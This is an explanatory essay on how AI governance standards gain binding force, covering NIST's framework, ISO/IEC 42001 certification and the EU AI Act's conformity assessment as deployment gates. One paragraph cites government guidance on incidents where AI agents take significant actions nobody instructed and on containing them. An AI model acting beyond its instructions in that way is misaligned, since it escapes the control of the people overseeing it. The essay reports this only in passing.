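# Binding and advisory AI governance standards, and whether deployment gates can be enforced

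## What makes an AI standard binding, and what a deployment gate is

AI governance standards set out how organisations that build, sell or use artificial intelligence should assign responsibility for a system, test it, keep records and respond when it fails. Governments, international standards bodies and AI companies have published them. Most are advisory, meaning no law requires anyone to follow them. Others are binding, and an organisation that breaches them can face a penalty, an order to stop, or the loss of a contract or permission.

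The difference between binding and advisory standards matters most when an organisation decides whether to put a system into use. Before then, a fault costs money to fix, but afterwards it can affect patients, borrowers or job applicants. A deployment gate is a checkpoint that a system must pass, on stated evidence, before anyone may release or use it. Many organisations have a step they call a gate, but it is harder to know whether that step would stop a system that people badly want to launch.

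### Two voluntary documents

The best-known advisory text in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine them. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, training and lines of responsibility across the organisation. Map covers what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the risks that testing finds. NIST lists outcomes for each function and lets readers decide how to reach them. For example, one Measure outcome is that the team has shown the system to be safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance".

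Each organisation sets that tolerance itself, because NIST does not prescribe one. NIST also sets no pass mark for any test, issues no certificates, and lets users pick the items that suit their resources. Under the framework, an organisation should know enough after the Map work to make an initial go/no-go decision, and the first Manage item is to determine whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risk, both "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". But the organisation that wants to launch also decides what counts as unacceptable, and it need not tell anyone what it decided. NIST acknowledges that using the framework alone will not provide the right incentives for managing risk.

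The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), in December 2023. It is stricter in tone than NIST's framework, using "shall" where NIST suggests. As a management-system standard, it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a particular product performs. Outside auditors such as DQS sell certification against it, but its requirements bind only organisations that choose to adopt it. The two documents agree on the point that matters for a launch. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to establish its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and NIST pairs that clause with its own item on setting risk tolerances in a table that matches its framework to the final draft of the standard.

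### How a voluntary text gains force

Standards range from advisory to binding. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, is close to the advisory end. It lists ten voluntary practices for incidents where AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. ("Super intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since an executive order of autumn 2026.) They include verifying and strengthening containment before letting the agents resume, and notifying the government. A company can skip all ten without breaching the document. Rules like those for new medicines are at the binding end, because a manufacturer generally may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it.

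How binding a text is depends on what happens to someone who ignores it, and that can change even if the text doesn't. This commonly happens in six ways.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to cite it in a statute. Colorado's AI act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required businesses that used AI for consequential decisions about people to run a risk management programme, and it named the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the criteria for judging that programme. When a statute names "the latest version" of a document, whoever revises the document also changes the legal test. NIST is now revising its framework. According to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate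 change.

The European Union uses a presumption of conformity. Its AI Act states duties in fairly general terms, and European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. For example, a maker of CV-screening software that followed a cited standard on record-keeping would not have to argue from scratch that its logs satisfy the Act. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to build its own proof of compliance. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, but that approval creates no presumption without a citation in the Official Journal.

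An affirmative defence is weaker and applies later. The defendant must prove facts that defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed, so the voluntary standard matters only after something has gone wrong. Texas law gives this defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

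Buyers can make a standard binding through their contracts, without a new AI law. The US Department of Defense used a contract clause to make SP 800-171, a NIST publication on cybersecurity, compulsory for contractors that handle certain sensitive information. A supplier that finds compliance too expensive can refuse the clause, but it then loses the work.

Pressure from supervisors is harder to place on the scale from advisory to binding, because a supervisor can give a text some force while denying that it does so. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for its examiners that covers sixteen areas of AI control, from permitted use to internal audit (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no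 supervisory expectations for banks, but still lists the main points for banks to be aware of when they consider deploying AI for new purposes. This advice seems sensible, since a bank that has read its examiners' framework will probably prepare for questions based on it.

The last route is through the courts. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a forecast and does not bind judges. Following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability, either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat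 owners liable for having no working radio receivers, although tugs did not generally carry them.

### The five parts of a gate

A text can take any of these routes and still leave it unclear who may halt a particular launch. DQS and its competitors, for instance, certify an organisation's management system, but the organisation must still decide whether to launch each product. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that the whole field shares this fault, and that none of the NIST framework, ISO standards, audits or even the EU AI Act determines whether a given system may run in a given place for a given purpose. This goes too far about the Act, which forbids a provider to market a high-risk system that has not undergone conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether it meets the legal requirements. The criticism is mostly fair for the voluntary texts. The NIST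 framework includes a go/no-go decision, but it sets no threshold and gives nobody the power to enforce a "no" against the organisation's wishes. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) finds a similar gap in the standards that apply to AI agents, which it says define what to control but not where in the running system someone checks an approval or blocks an action.

A gate that can hold has five parts:

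- a trigger, the event that brings a system to the gate
- the evidence that the people who want to launch must produce
- a person or body who decides on that evidence
- the power to stop the launch if the decision is no
- a route for exceptions, which settles who may excuse a system and on what terms

A hypothetical hospital has bought a triage tool that ranks everyone who arrives at the emergency department by urgency, based on their vital signs and the nurse's notes.

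The hospital's trigger is the first live ranking that any nurse will see. The gate applies again whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital extends the tool to another site. The trigger depends on what the tool can do to patients, regardless of how advanced it is. The OCC gives bank examiners the same advice, noting that a simple rules-based agent allowed to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Without this trigger, a trial on two night shifts can gradually become the normal service with no clear date on which the review was due.

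To gather evidence, the hospital runs the tool alongside its nurses for four weeks without showing them its rankings. The hospital decides beforehand that the tool passes only if it ranks as non-urgent no more than two in a hundred of the patients who turn out to need intensive care. It also requires the team to report results for patients over 75 separately. If the rule asked only for "appropriate testing", the vendor would supply accuracy figures from other hospitals, and anyone who objected would have only a personal hunch to offer in response.

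The chief medical officer decides whether deployment goes ahead. She does not run the project, and her budget gains nothing from it. Without her or somebody like her, the results go to a committee of eleven people, who all see them but do not refuse deployment.

Her refusal counts because the tool cannot read live patient records without an access key, which the IT department issues only with her signature. She can also withdraw it. Without that power, she could still write a memo against the launch, but the operations director, who has a contract that starts on Monday, could go ahead anyway. The gate would then be advisory, though it could look the same from outside as a binding one, with the same forms and the same meeting.

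During a bad week of influenza, the department wants to use the tool before the trial has ended. The hospital's rules allow a waiver, which is a formal decision to excuse a system from a requirement that applies to it. Only the board's safety committee can grant one, in writing and for at most fourteen days. While the waiver is in effect, a second nurse must check every low ranking.

A gate with no route for exceptions is stricter on paper, but when influenza arrives, staff who believe they are helping patients will look for a way round it. Someone might borrow a key, or the project lead might start calling the tool a "dashboard", which the rule does not cover. The second move is reclassification, which means shifting a system into a lower risk category so that the requirement no longer applies. An informal exception has no named approver and no end date, and after two or three of them everyone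 knows that the rule can be ignored when the department is busy. This argument is less certain than those for the other four parts, because a disciplined hospital might keep to an absolute rule for years. A waiver that the operations director could sign alone would do at least as much damage as having no waiver.

### Delivery pressure

The operations director's Monday contract is an instance of delivery pressure, the push to release on time that comes from deadlines, customers, competitors or investors. A simple inequality shows when it wins. The reasoning follows the economics of law enforcement that Gary Becker set out in 1968, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. An organisation that looks only at cost waits at the gate if

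D < pF + L

where D is the cost of the delay, p the chance that someone catches and penalises the organisation for going ahead, F the penalty, and L the other losses it expects from going ahead, such as damages, lost customers or the cost of withdrawing a faulty product.

Suppose a software company faces three more weeks of testing, and each week of delay costs it $400,000. D is then $1.2 million. The penalty for launching without approval is $5 million, the company puts the chance of paying it at one in ten, and it expects other losses of $300,000. The right-hand side comes to $800,000, so the company launches. Rearranging the inequality gives the chance of a penalty that would make it wait:

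p > (D − L) / F

With these figures, p has to exceed 18 per cent. A regulator could raise p by hiring more inspectors, or a legislature could instead raise F above $9 million. Inspection cannot help if the law caps the penalty at $800,000, because F and L then total $1.1 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company launches even if it is certain to pay.

For a purely advisory standard, F is zero, and the organisation waits only if D is less than L. The six routes affect different terms. A statute with a fine attached raises F. A contract clause or a negligence suit raises L, and a supervisor who asks questions mostly raises p by making it more likely that somebody notices. An affirmative defence lowers the expected penalty for organisations that followed the standard, which gives them a reason to follow it before anyone sues.

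D also grows as the launch approaches. Six months before a launch, a company can fit in three more weeks of testing by changing its schedule. Two days before, it has promised the date to customers, paid for advertising and perhaps told its investors. A gate that would hold six months before the launch can therefore fail two days before it, even with the same penalty, which is a reason to demand the evidence early.

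The inequality describes gates that rely on the threat of a penalty. At the hospital, a project team without an access key cannot launch, so it cannot weigh a fine against a delay. The pressure to launch shifts to the people who can issue the key or grant the waiver.

The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats the organisation as a single decision-maker with one set of accounts, but a product manager may lose a bonus over a missed date and never pay any part of a fine. It counts harm to outsiders only so far as the organisation expects to pay for it, and it assumes that people estimate p sensibly, which they may not do in the week of a launch. It also omits professional duty and personal liability. The chief medical officer may refuse to approve the tool because she thinks it unsafe for patients, whatever D is. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an officer who could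 lose a medical licence, or whom a statute makes personally responsible, may well refuse even when the company's calculation favours launching.

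## ISO/IEC 42001: what a certificate for AI management proves

A certified company that breaches ISO/IEC 42001 can lose its certificate and any customers who require one, though no regulator fines it for the breach. That loss is part of L in the inequality above. How much it matters compared with meeting a launch date depends on what the standard requires at release and how soon an auditor would notice a breach.

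### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbering with ISO's standards for quality (ISO 9001), environmental management (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Clause 4 requires an organisation to work out what its AI systems are for, whether it develops, provides or uses them, and which parts of its business the management system will cover. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning authority. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 covers staff, resources and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and their causes.

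Most of the requirements that bear on a release are in clause 6. The organisation must design its AI risk assessment (6.1.2) so that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results. For each risk, the assessors estimate the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood. They then compare the result with the organisation's own risk criteria.

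In the next step, risk treatment (6.1.3), the organisation decides what to do about each risk, picks its controls and writes a treatment plan. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, and ISO/IEC add in a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. "Designated management" must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk, but the standard does not require the approver to be independent of the project.

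The impact assessment (6.1.4) covers how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the organisation. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a plain-English checklist from a certification body, advises paying special attention to groups such as children, elderly people and workers, and recording anticipated failures. Under clause 8, the organisation repeats its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A new model version could therefore trigger new assessments if the organisation considers the change significant.

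### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, ranging from AI policy and data quality to relations with suppliers. The organisation compares its chosen controls with this list and adds any others it needs. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, with a reason for every control it includes or leaves out. It can leave out a control that the risk assessment did not find necessary, and may justify an exclusion for all its systems or only for specific ones.

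This statement is the closest thing in the standard to an exceptions process, and the organisation writes it without asking anyone outside. Many exclusions are harmless. A retailer that only uses bought-in software has little reason to document model design. A developer that left out testing altogether would struggle to justify that to an auditor. The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a bank rates its customer chatbot as low-risk and excludes the testing control for that system. The bank has a documented reason, and an auditor who objects has to dispute the risk assessment behind it.

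### Whether the standard can stop a launch

Several Annex A controls could serve as a release checkpoint. A.6.1.3 covers the development process, including release criteria, and A.6.2.4 covers testing against them. A.9.2 covers the approvals an organisation needs before it uses a system, whoever built it. Under A.6.2.5, the closest to a deployment gate, the organisation documents a deployment plan and ensures that the system meets appropriate requirements before deployment. The consultancy AvISO's examples of such requirements are passing tests, reaching performance targets, completing user trials and obtaining management sign-offs.

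The organisation sets all of these itself and decides what happens after a failure. According to ISOQAR, an organisation whose system misses its criteria should reassess the intended use, adjust performance standards and mitigate the impacts. That list does not include refusing the release. ISOQAR is paraphrasing guidance, so its exact wording should not be given too much weight, but no clause or control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to withhold a system that has failed a test. By contrast, *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for approving AI agents, includes a decision not to deploy as one possible result of failed testing.

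In its table matching the two documents, NIST pairs its own go/no-go item with guidance on the Annex A controls for testing, development and use, but not with anything in clauses 4 to 10. So an organisation can exclude the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that come closest to a launch decision if it gives a reason.

The standard still has some effect on a launch. Suppose the hospital with the triage tool holds a certificate, and its deployment plan sets a limit of two missed intensive-care patients in a hundred. The trial finds three. If the operations director launches anyway, the hospital has broken its own plan, and an auditor can record a failure to conform. But if managers first raise the limit to four, document their reasons and accept the remaining risk, the same launch conforms. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore lets an outsider check whether an organisation followed its own release rule, but the organisation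 can change the rule. The check is also weak when the plan requires only "satisfactory accuracy", because almost any result could be said to meet it.

ISO/IEC 42005, a companion document that gives guidance on impact assessments, could make the criteria firmer. Cuneo and colleagues note that it addresses thresholds and approvals. However, auditors do not certify against it, so a certified organisation can ignore it.

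### The certification chain

Certification bodies, most of them commercial firms, audit organisations and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, check that certification bodies are competent. A firm can generally sell certificates without accreditation, so a careful buyer looks for the accreditation body's mark.

Accredited firms follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC published a supplement for AI, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006. Firms issued the earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before it was published.

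The final draft of the supplement, which ISO/IEC prepared in January 2025, has detailed rules on conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Its staff may teach public training courses if they offer only generic information.

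The draft also requires an audit team to understand AI methods, the relevant legal obligations and the client's line of business, so a team for a fraud-detection company needs different expertise from a team for a maker of automated vehicles. No single auditor needs all of this knowledge, as long as the team has it collectively. A certification body must also hold insurance or equivalent cover in case its clients suffer damage. According to a note, this cover applies only to damage from organisational breaches of ISO/IEC 42001, not to product liability.

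Under the general rules, an initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the system works as described. At the hospital, they might pick one AI tool and ask for its impact assessment, its test results and the signed approval for its release. They would not normally rerun the tests.

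The auditors report each nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the organisation has not fulfilled. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the organisation must fix it before it can be certified. For a minor one, the organisation needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone who did not take part in the audit then makes the certification decision.

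A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a smaller surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in years when a full recertification audit is due. If they find the management system has seriously or persistently failed, or if the client refuses an audit, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the client still does not resolve the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

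For a company under delivery pressure, the audit timetable matters more than the severity of the sanction. A product team that skips a sign-off a month after a surveillance audit may have eleven months before an auditor comes back. Auditors also work from samples, so they may never look at that product. If they find the breach, the company can usually keep its certificate by correcting the process. Withdrawing the certificate would not take the product off the market, because the certification body has no power over the product.

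### What one company's certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the activities in its scope statement. ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) recommends that this statement identify the organisation's role, its AI activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The announcement listed four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not list Amazon Rekognition, the company's image and face analysis service, so a police force or shop using Rekognition at the time could not rely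 on this certificate.

The certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but not how another company trained a model offered there or what a customer builds with it. If an insurer used Bedrock to build a claims assistant, AWS's certificate would not cover the assistant. AWS can also add a new model to Bedrock without changing that list.

A buyer also cannot learn from a list of services which controls the company excluded. The buyer needs the statement of applicability for that, and the standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A large customer can probably get this information under a confidentiality agreement, but a member of the public probably cannot.

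### Procedures and products

Saparning's criticism of voluntary texts also applies to certificates, because an organisation can comply with ISO standards and still deploy an AI system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in its particular setting. ISO/IEC certification rules treat product certification separately. A product scheme may reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests, but other standards govern a mark on the product itself.

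A worked example from the audit company Eticas shows what a product test can add. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published benchmark results to grade how readily GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from March 2023, revealed email addresses it had received earlier in the same conversation. The model disclosed them in 0 per cent of trials when testers simply asked, 51 per cent after one example of a model giving such information away, and 84 per cent after three examples. Eticas grades on the worst result instead of the average, so the model received an E, the lowest grade.

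A company using that model could have held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and kept a good file on privacy risk without producing any of these figures. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that frameworks of this kind require organisations to assess risks but give limited guidance on how to measure qualities such as "fairness". Their company sells tests that measure these qualities, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the text of the standard supports it.

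Defenders of management systems reply that process controls catch failures that no single test would find, and the same figures support them. A team that ran only the simplest test would have seen 0 per cent and passed the model. It would try the harder versions only if somebody had asked how people might misuse the system, and the impact assessment requires that question. Annex A also has controls for faults that appear later, including monitoring for errors and changes in the data, event logs, and a confidential channel for staff to report concerns without reprisals. A triage tool that passed its trial in June might do badly in January, when the patients are different, and a nurse could be the first to notice.

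The reply is persuasive about what happens after a launch but weaker for the launch decision, because monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. It also assumes that the organisation carries out its procedures, and there is evidence from older standards about whether organisations do.

### Real and symbolic adoption

Researchers distinguish substantive adoption, where a standard changes daily work, from symbolic adoption, where an organisation gets the certificate and carries on as before. The evidence on ISO 9001 is mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of the standard with similar non-adopters. Adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

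Commercial success of this kind does not show that the work improved. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed US manufacturing facilities over eleven years and also found faster growth after certification, but operational improvements did not explain it. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers, which suggests that the certificate helped mainly by reassuring customers.

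ISO 14001 has a better result on regulatory compliance, the outcome that regulators care about. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the standard improved their compliance with government regulations. However, well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. Outcomes are harder to measure for ISO/IEC 27001, the most similar standard to ISO/IEC 42001, because companies do not publish comparable figures on security breaches.

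The clearest evidence about auditors comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, although it did not involve a management-system standard. Plants there ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. For one group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The ban on consulting removes one conflict of interest from ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but organisations seeking a certificate still choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat plants ordinarily did.

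Evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 itself is much thinner and comes largely from people with a stake in it. For example, the audit firm Schellman and StackAware published an account of how StackAware met the requirements on risk and impact assessment. Such accounts can help other applicants, but they have no comparison group and do not measure whether the certified company's AI systems cause less harm. Measuring that would require incident or error rates from before and after certification, alongside those of similar companies without a certificate.

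The older findings about incentives probably carry over well, since the AI standard has the same structure, kind of certification body and way of paying for audits. The favourable result for ISO 14001 transfers less well. The facilities in that study already faced environmental laws with measurable limits and government inspectors, so the standard helped them meet duties that the government enforced. Many AI systems have no comparable limits. They can also change several times between annual audits, whereas a factory's equipment may stay the same for years.

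*Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed firms in China with ISO 9000 certificates and found that how fully they complied with the standard depended on their customers' preferences, monitoring and likely sanctions. If AI suppliers behave similarly, a certificate is stronger evidence of compliance when customers ask to see the statement of applicability and the test results behind a release, and would switch suppliers if these were poor.

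## The EU AI Act: legal duties that waited for their standards

EU law will require suppliers of some AI systems to keep test results and records of releases, whether or not a customer asks for them. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans nine practices and leaves most AI systems with few new duties. Its heaviest requirements apply to systems it calls high-risk. A company may not put a high-risk system on the EU market until someone has established that it meets those requirements.

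The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The steps a hypothetical company in Ghent would take to sell employers software that ranks job applicants show what the Act requires and how much of that depends on the standards.

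### Whether the software is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies when EU product law requires an outside body to assess a product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the AI system is either that product or a safety component of it. The second depends on the system's intended use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, credit and policing, and one entry covers software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

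On the Annex III route, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. The provider is the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. A small statistical model trained on past hires is high-risk if it ranks applicants, but a far more capable chatbot that only answers staff questions about parental leave probably is not.

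Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that only converts CVs into a single format would probably qualify. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and profiling includes processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone's performance at work. The Ghent company's software evaluates applicants from their CVs, so it almost certainly cannot qualify.

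Other products are harder to classify. A rival might sell a tool that highlights "relevant experience" in each CV and describe this as preparatory work. If busy recruiters then read only the CVs with the most highlighting, the tool is in effect ranking applicants.

The rival decides for itself whether it is exempt. It must write down its assessment before it sells the tool, enter the tool in an EU database and give the assessment to any authority that asks. The 2026 regulation kept the database entry but removed its short summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders can therefore see which of the four grounds for exemption a company has claimed, but not why the company thinks that ground applies. An authority that disagrees can treat the system as high-risk, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

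The Commission had to give providers guidelines on these borderline cases by 2 February 2026. It missed that date because officials wanted more time to consider comments, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported. By June it had released a draft that covers classification thresholds and the role of human oversight, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

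### What the provider must prepare

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The Ghent company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when employers use the software as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways, such as rejecting everyone below the top twenty without reading their applications. The company must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add safeguards for the risks it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and training they need.

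The company must also test the software before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so it cannot choose a pass mark to fit the result. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do not require this. The Act does not set the pass mark, though. If the company decides that the software may shortlist qualified women at no less than 90 per cent of the rate for qualified men, nothing in Article 9 shows whether 90 per cent is high enough. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

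Articles 10 to 15 add requirements for training data, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The evidence for all of this goes into a technical file under Article 11, which the company must complete before the launch and then keep up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents:

- the system's purpose, design and training data
- the test procedures and metrics, with test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
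- the arrangements for human oversight and for monitoring after release
- the standards that the provider followed or, where it did not follow them, a detailed description of what it did instead

This documentation covers the full lifecycle, and the company must keep it for ten years after the launch. A signed and dated test report matters most if something goes wrong, because an investigator can then see who knew about a failed test before the release. Under the 2026 changes, small companies and slightly larger firms (small mid-caps) may give the same information in a simpler form.

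Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for running this work. The system must cover thirteen items, including a strategy for complying with the Act, test procedures for each stage of development, data management, incident reports to authorities, and an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The company may scale these procedures to its size, but it must still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

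### Who decides that the system conforms

The conformity assessment under Article 43 is the deployment gate, and the Ghent company carries it out itself through a procedure called internal control. Its staff verify that the quality management system meets Article 17, examine the technical file against the requirements, and check that the way they designed the software matches the file. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes legal responsibility for the result. It adds the CE marking, in digital form if necessary, and registers itself and the software in the EU database. It can complete every step without showing its technical file to anyone outside the company.

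Notified bodies, the outside assessors that national authorities designate, have a role only for some systems. Within Annex III, they currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to recital 43 of the 2026 regulation.

| System | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Applicant ranking, exam scoring, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
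| Other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

The hospital's triage tool from the first section would face a stricter assessment than the Ghent software. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, but the tool is probably also a medical device, and the 2026 regulation settles that when both apply, the provider follows the procedure in the product law. For most software that guides treatment, this requires a certificate from a notified body. If the body refused one, the vendor could not lawfully sell the tool.

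Standards can also determine who assesses a system. A maker of emotion-recognition software may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. For high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 lets them use it only if standards or specifications cover all the technical requirements.

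Legislators relied on self-assessment because certifiers had experience with product safety but little with harms such as discrimination. The Act therefore limits certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase", though the Commission can later extend outside assessment to other uses in Annex III. Until then, the decision rests with people whose employer wants to launch. The hospital avoided this by giving the decision to a chief medical officer outside the project. The Act requires an accountability framework but does not require the person who signs the declaration to be independent of the sales team.

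The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that it planned and documented in the first assessment. A company that expects to retrain its model every quarter therefore has good reason to describe the retraining in detail from the start.

### Exceptions, withdrawal and fines

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may let a system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete. Providers cannot grant themselves this waiver. It is available only for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and apply for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard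 the system's outputs. An employer's autumn hiring season would not qualify, so the Ghent company can lawfully bring its launch forward only by finishing its assessment early.

If the company sells the software anyway, the authority can demand its documents and test data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If it finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within fifteen working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Providers must themselves correct, disable or withdraw a system once they have reason to think it does not comply.

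A provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 regulation extended this rule to small mid-caps. The change cut the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

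Under the earlier inequality, the fine may do little to deter a small provider. If the Ghent company turns over €10 million a year, F cannot exceed €300,000. If each week of delay costs it €50,000, seven more weeks of testing would cost €350,000, so the fine alone would not justify waiting even if the company were certain to pay it. An order to withdraw the software could cost far more, since every customer would lose the product at once. That cost is part of L, and for a small company it is probably the stronger reason to wait.

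The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises some systems. It would supervise the ranking software, for example, if the software's maker had also developed the general-purpose model underneath it. Under powers the European Union added in 2026, the Office can impose a penalty for each day that a company ignores its orders, up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A daily penalty is harder to treat as a cost of launching on time than a one-off fine, because the total grows until the company complies.

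All of these powers except the waiver apply after the launch. Officials can use them to take the Ghent software off the market, but no official has to look at it before the launch.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Article 9 requires thresholds but doesn't specify how to measure bias in a ranking or how many test applicants are enough. Harmonised standards should supply this detail. Expert committees at CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write the standards, and the Commission decides whether to cite them in the Official Journal.

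Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity, but under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, describes citation as the Commission's formal recognition that a standard is adequate. Smith points out that the standards bodies could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

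A company with few lawyers and a launch deadline will usually find it quicker to follow a cited standard than to prove that its own methods are as good.

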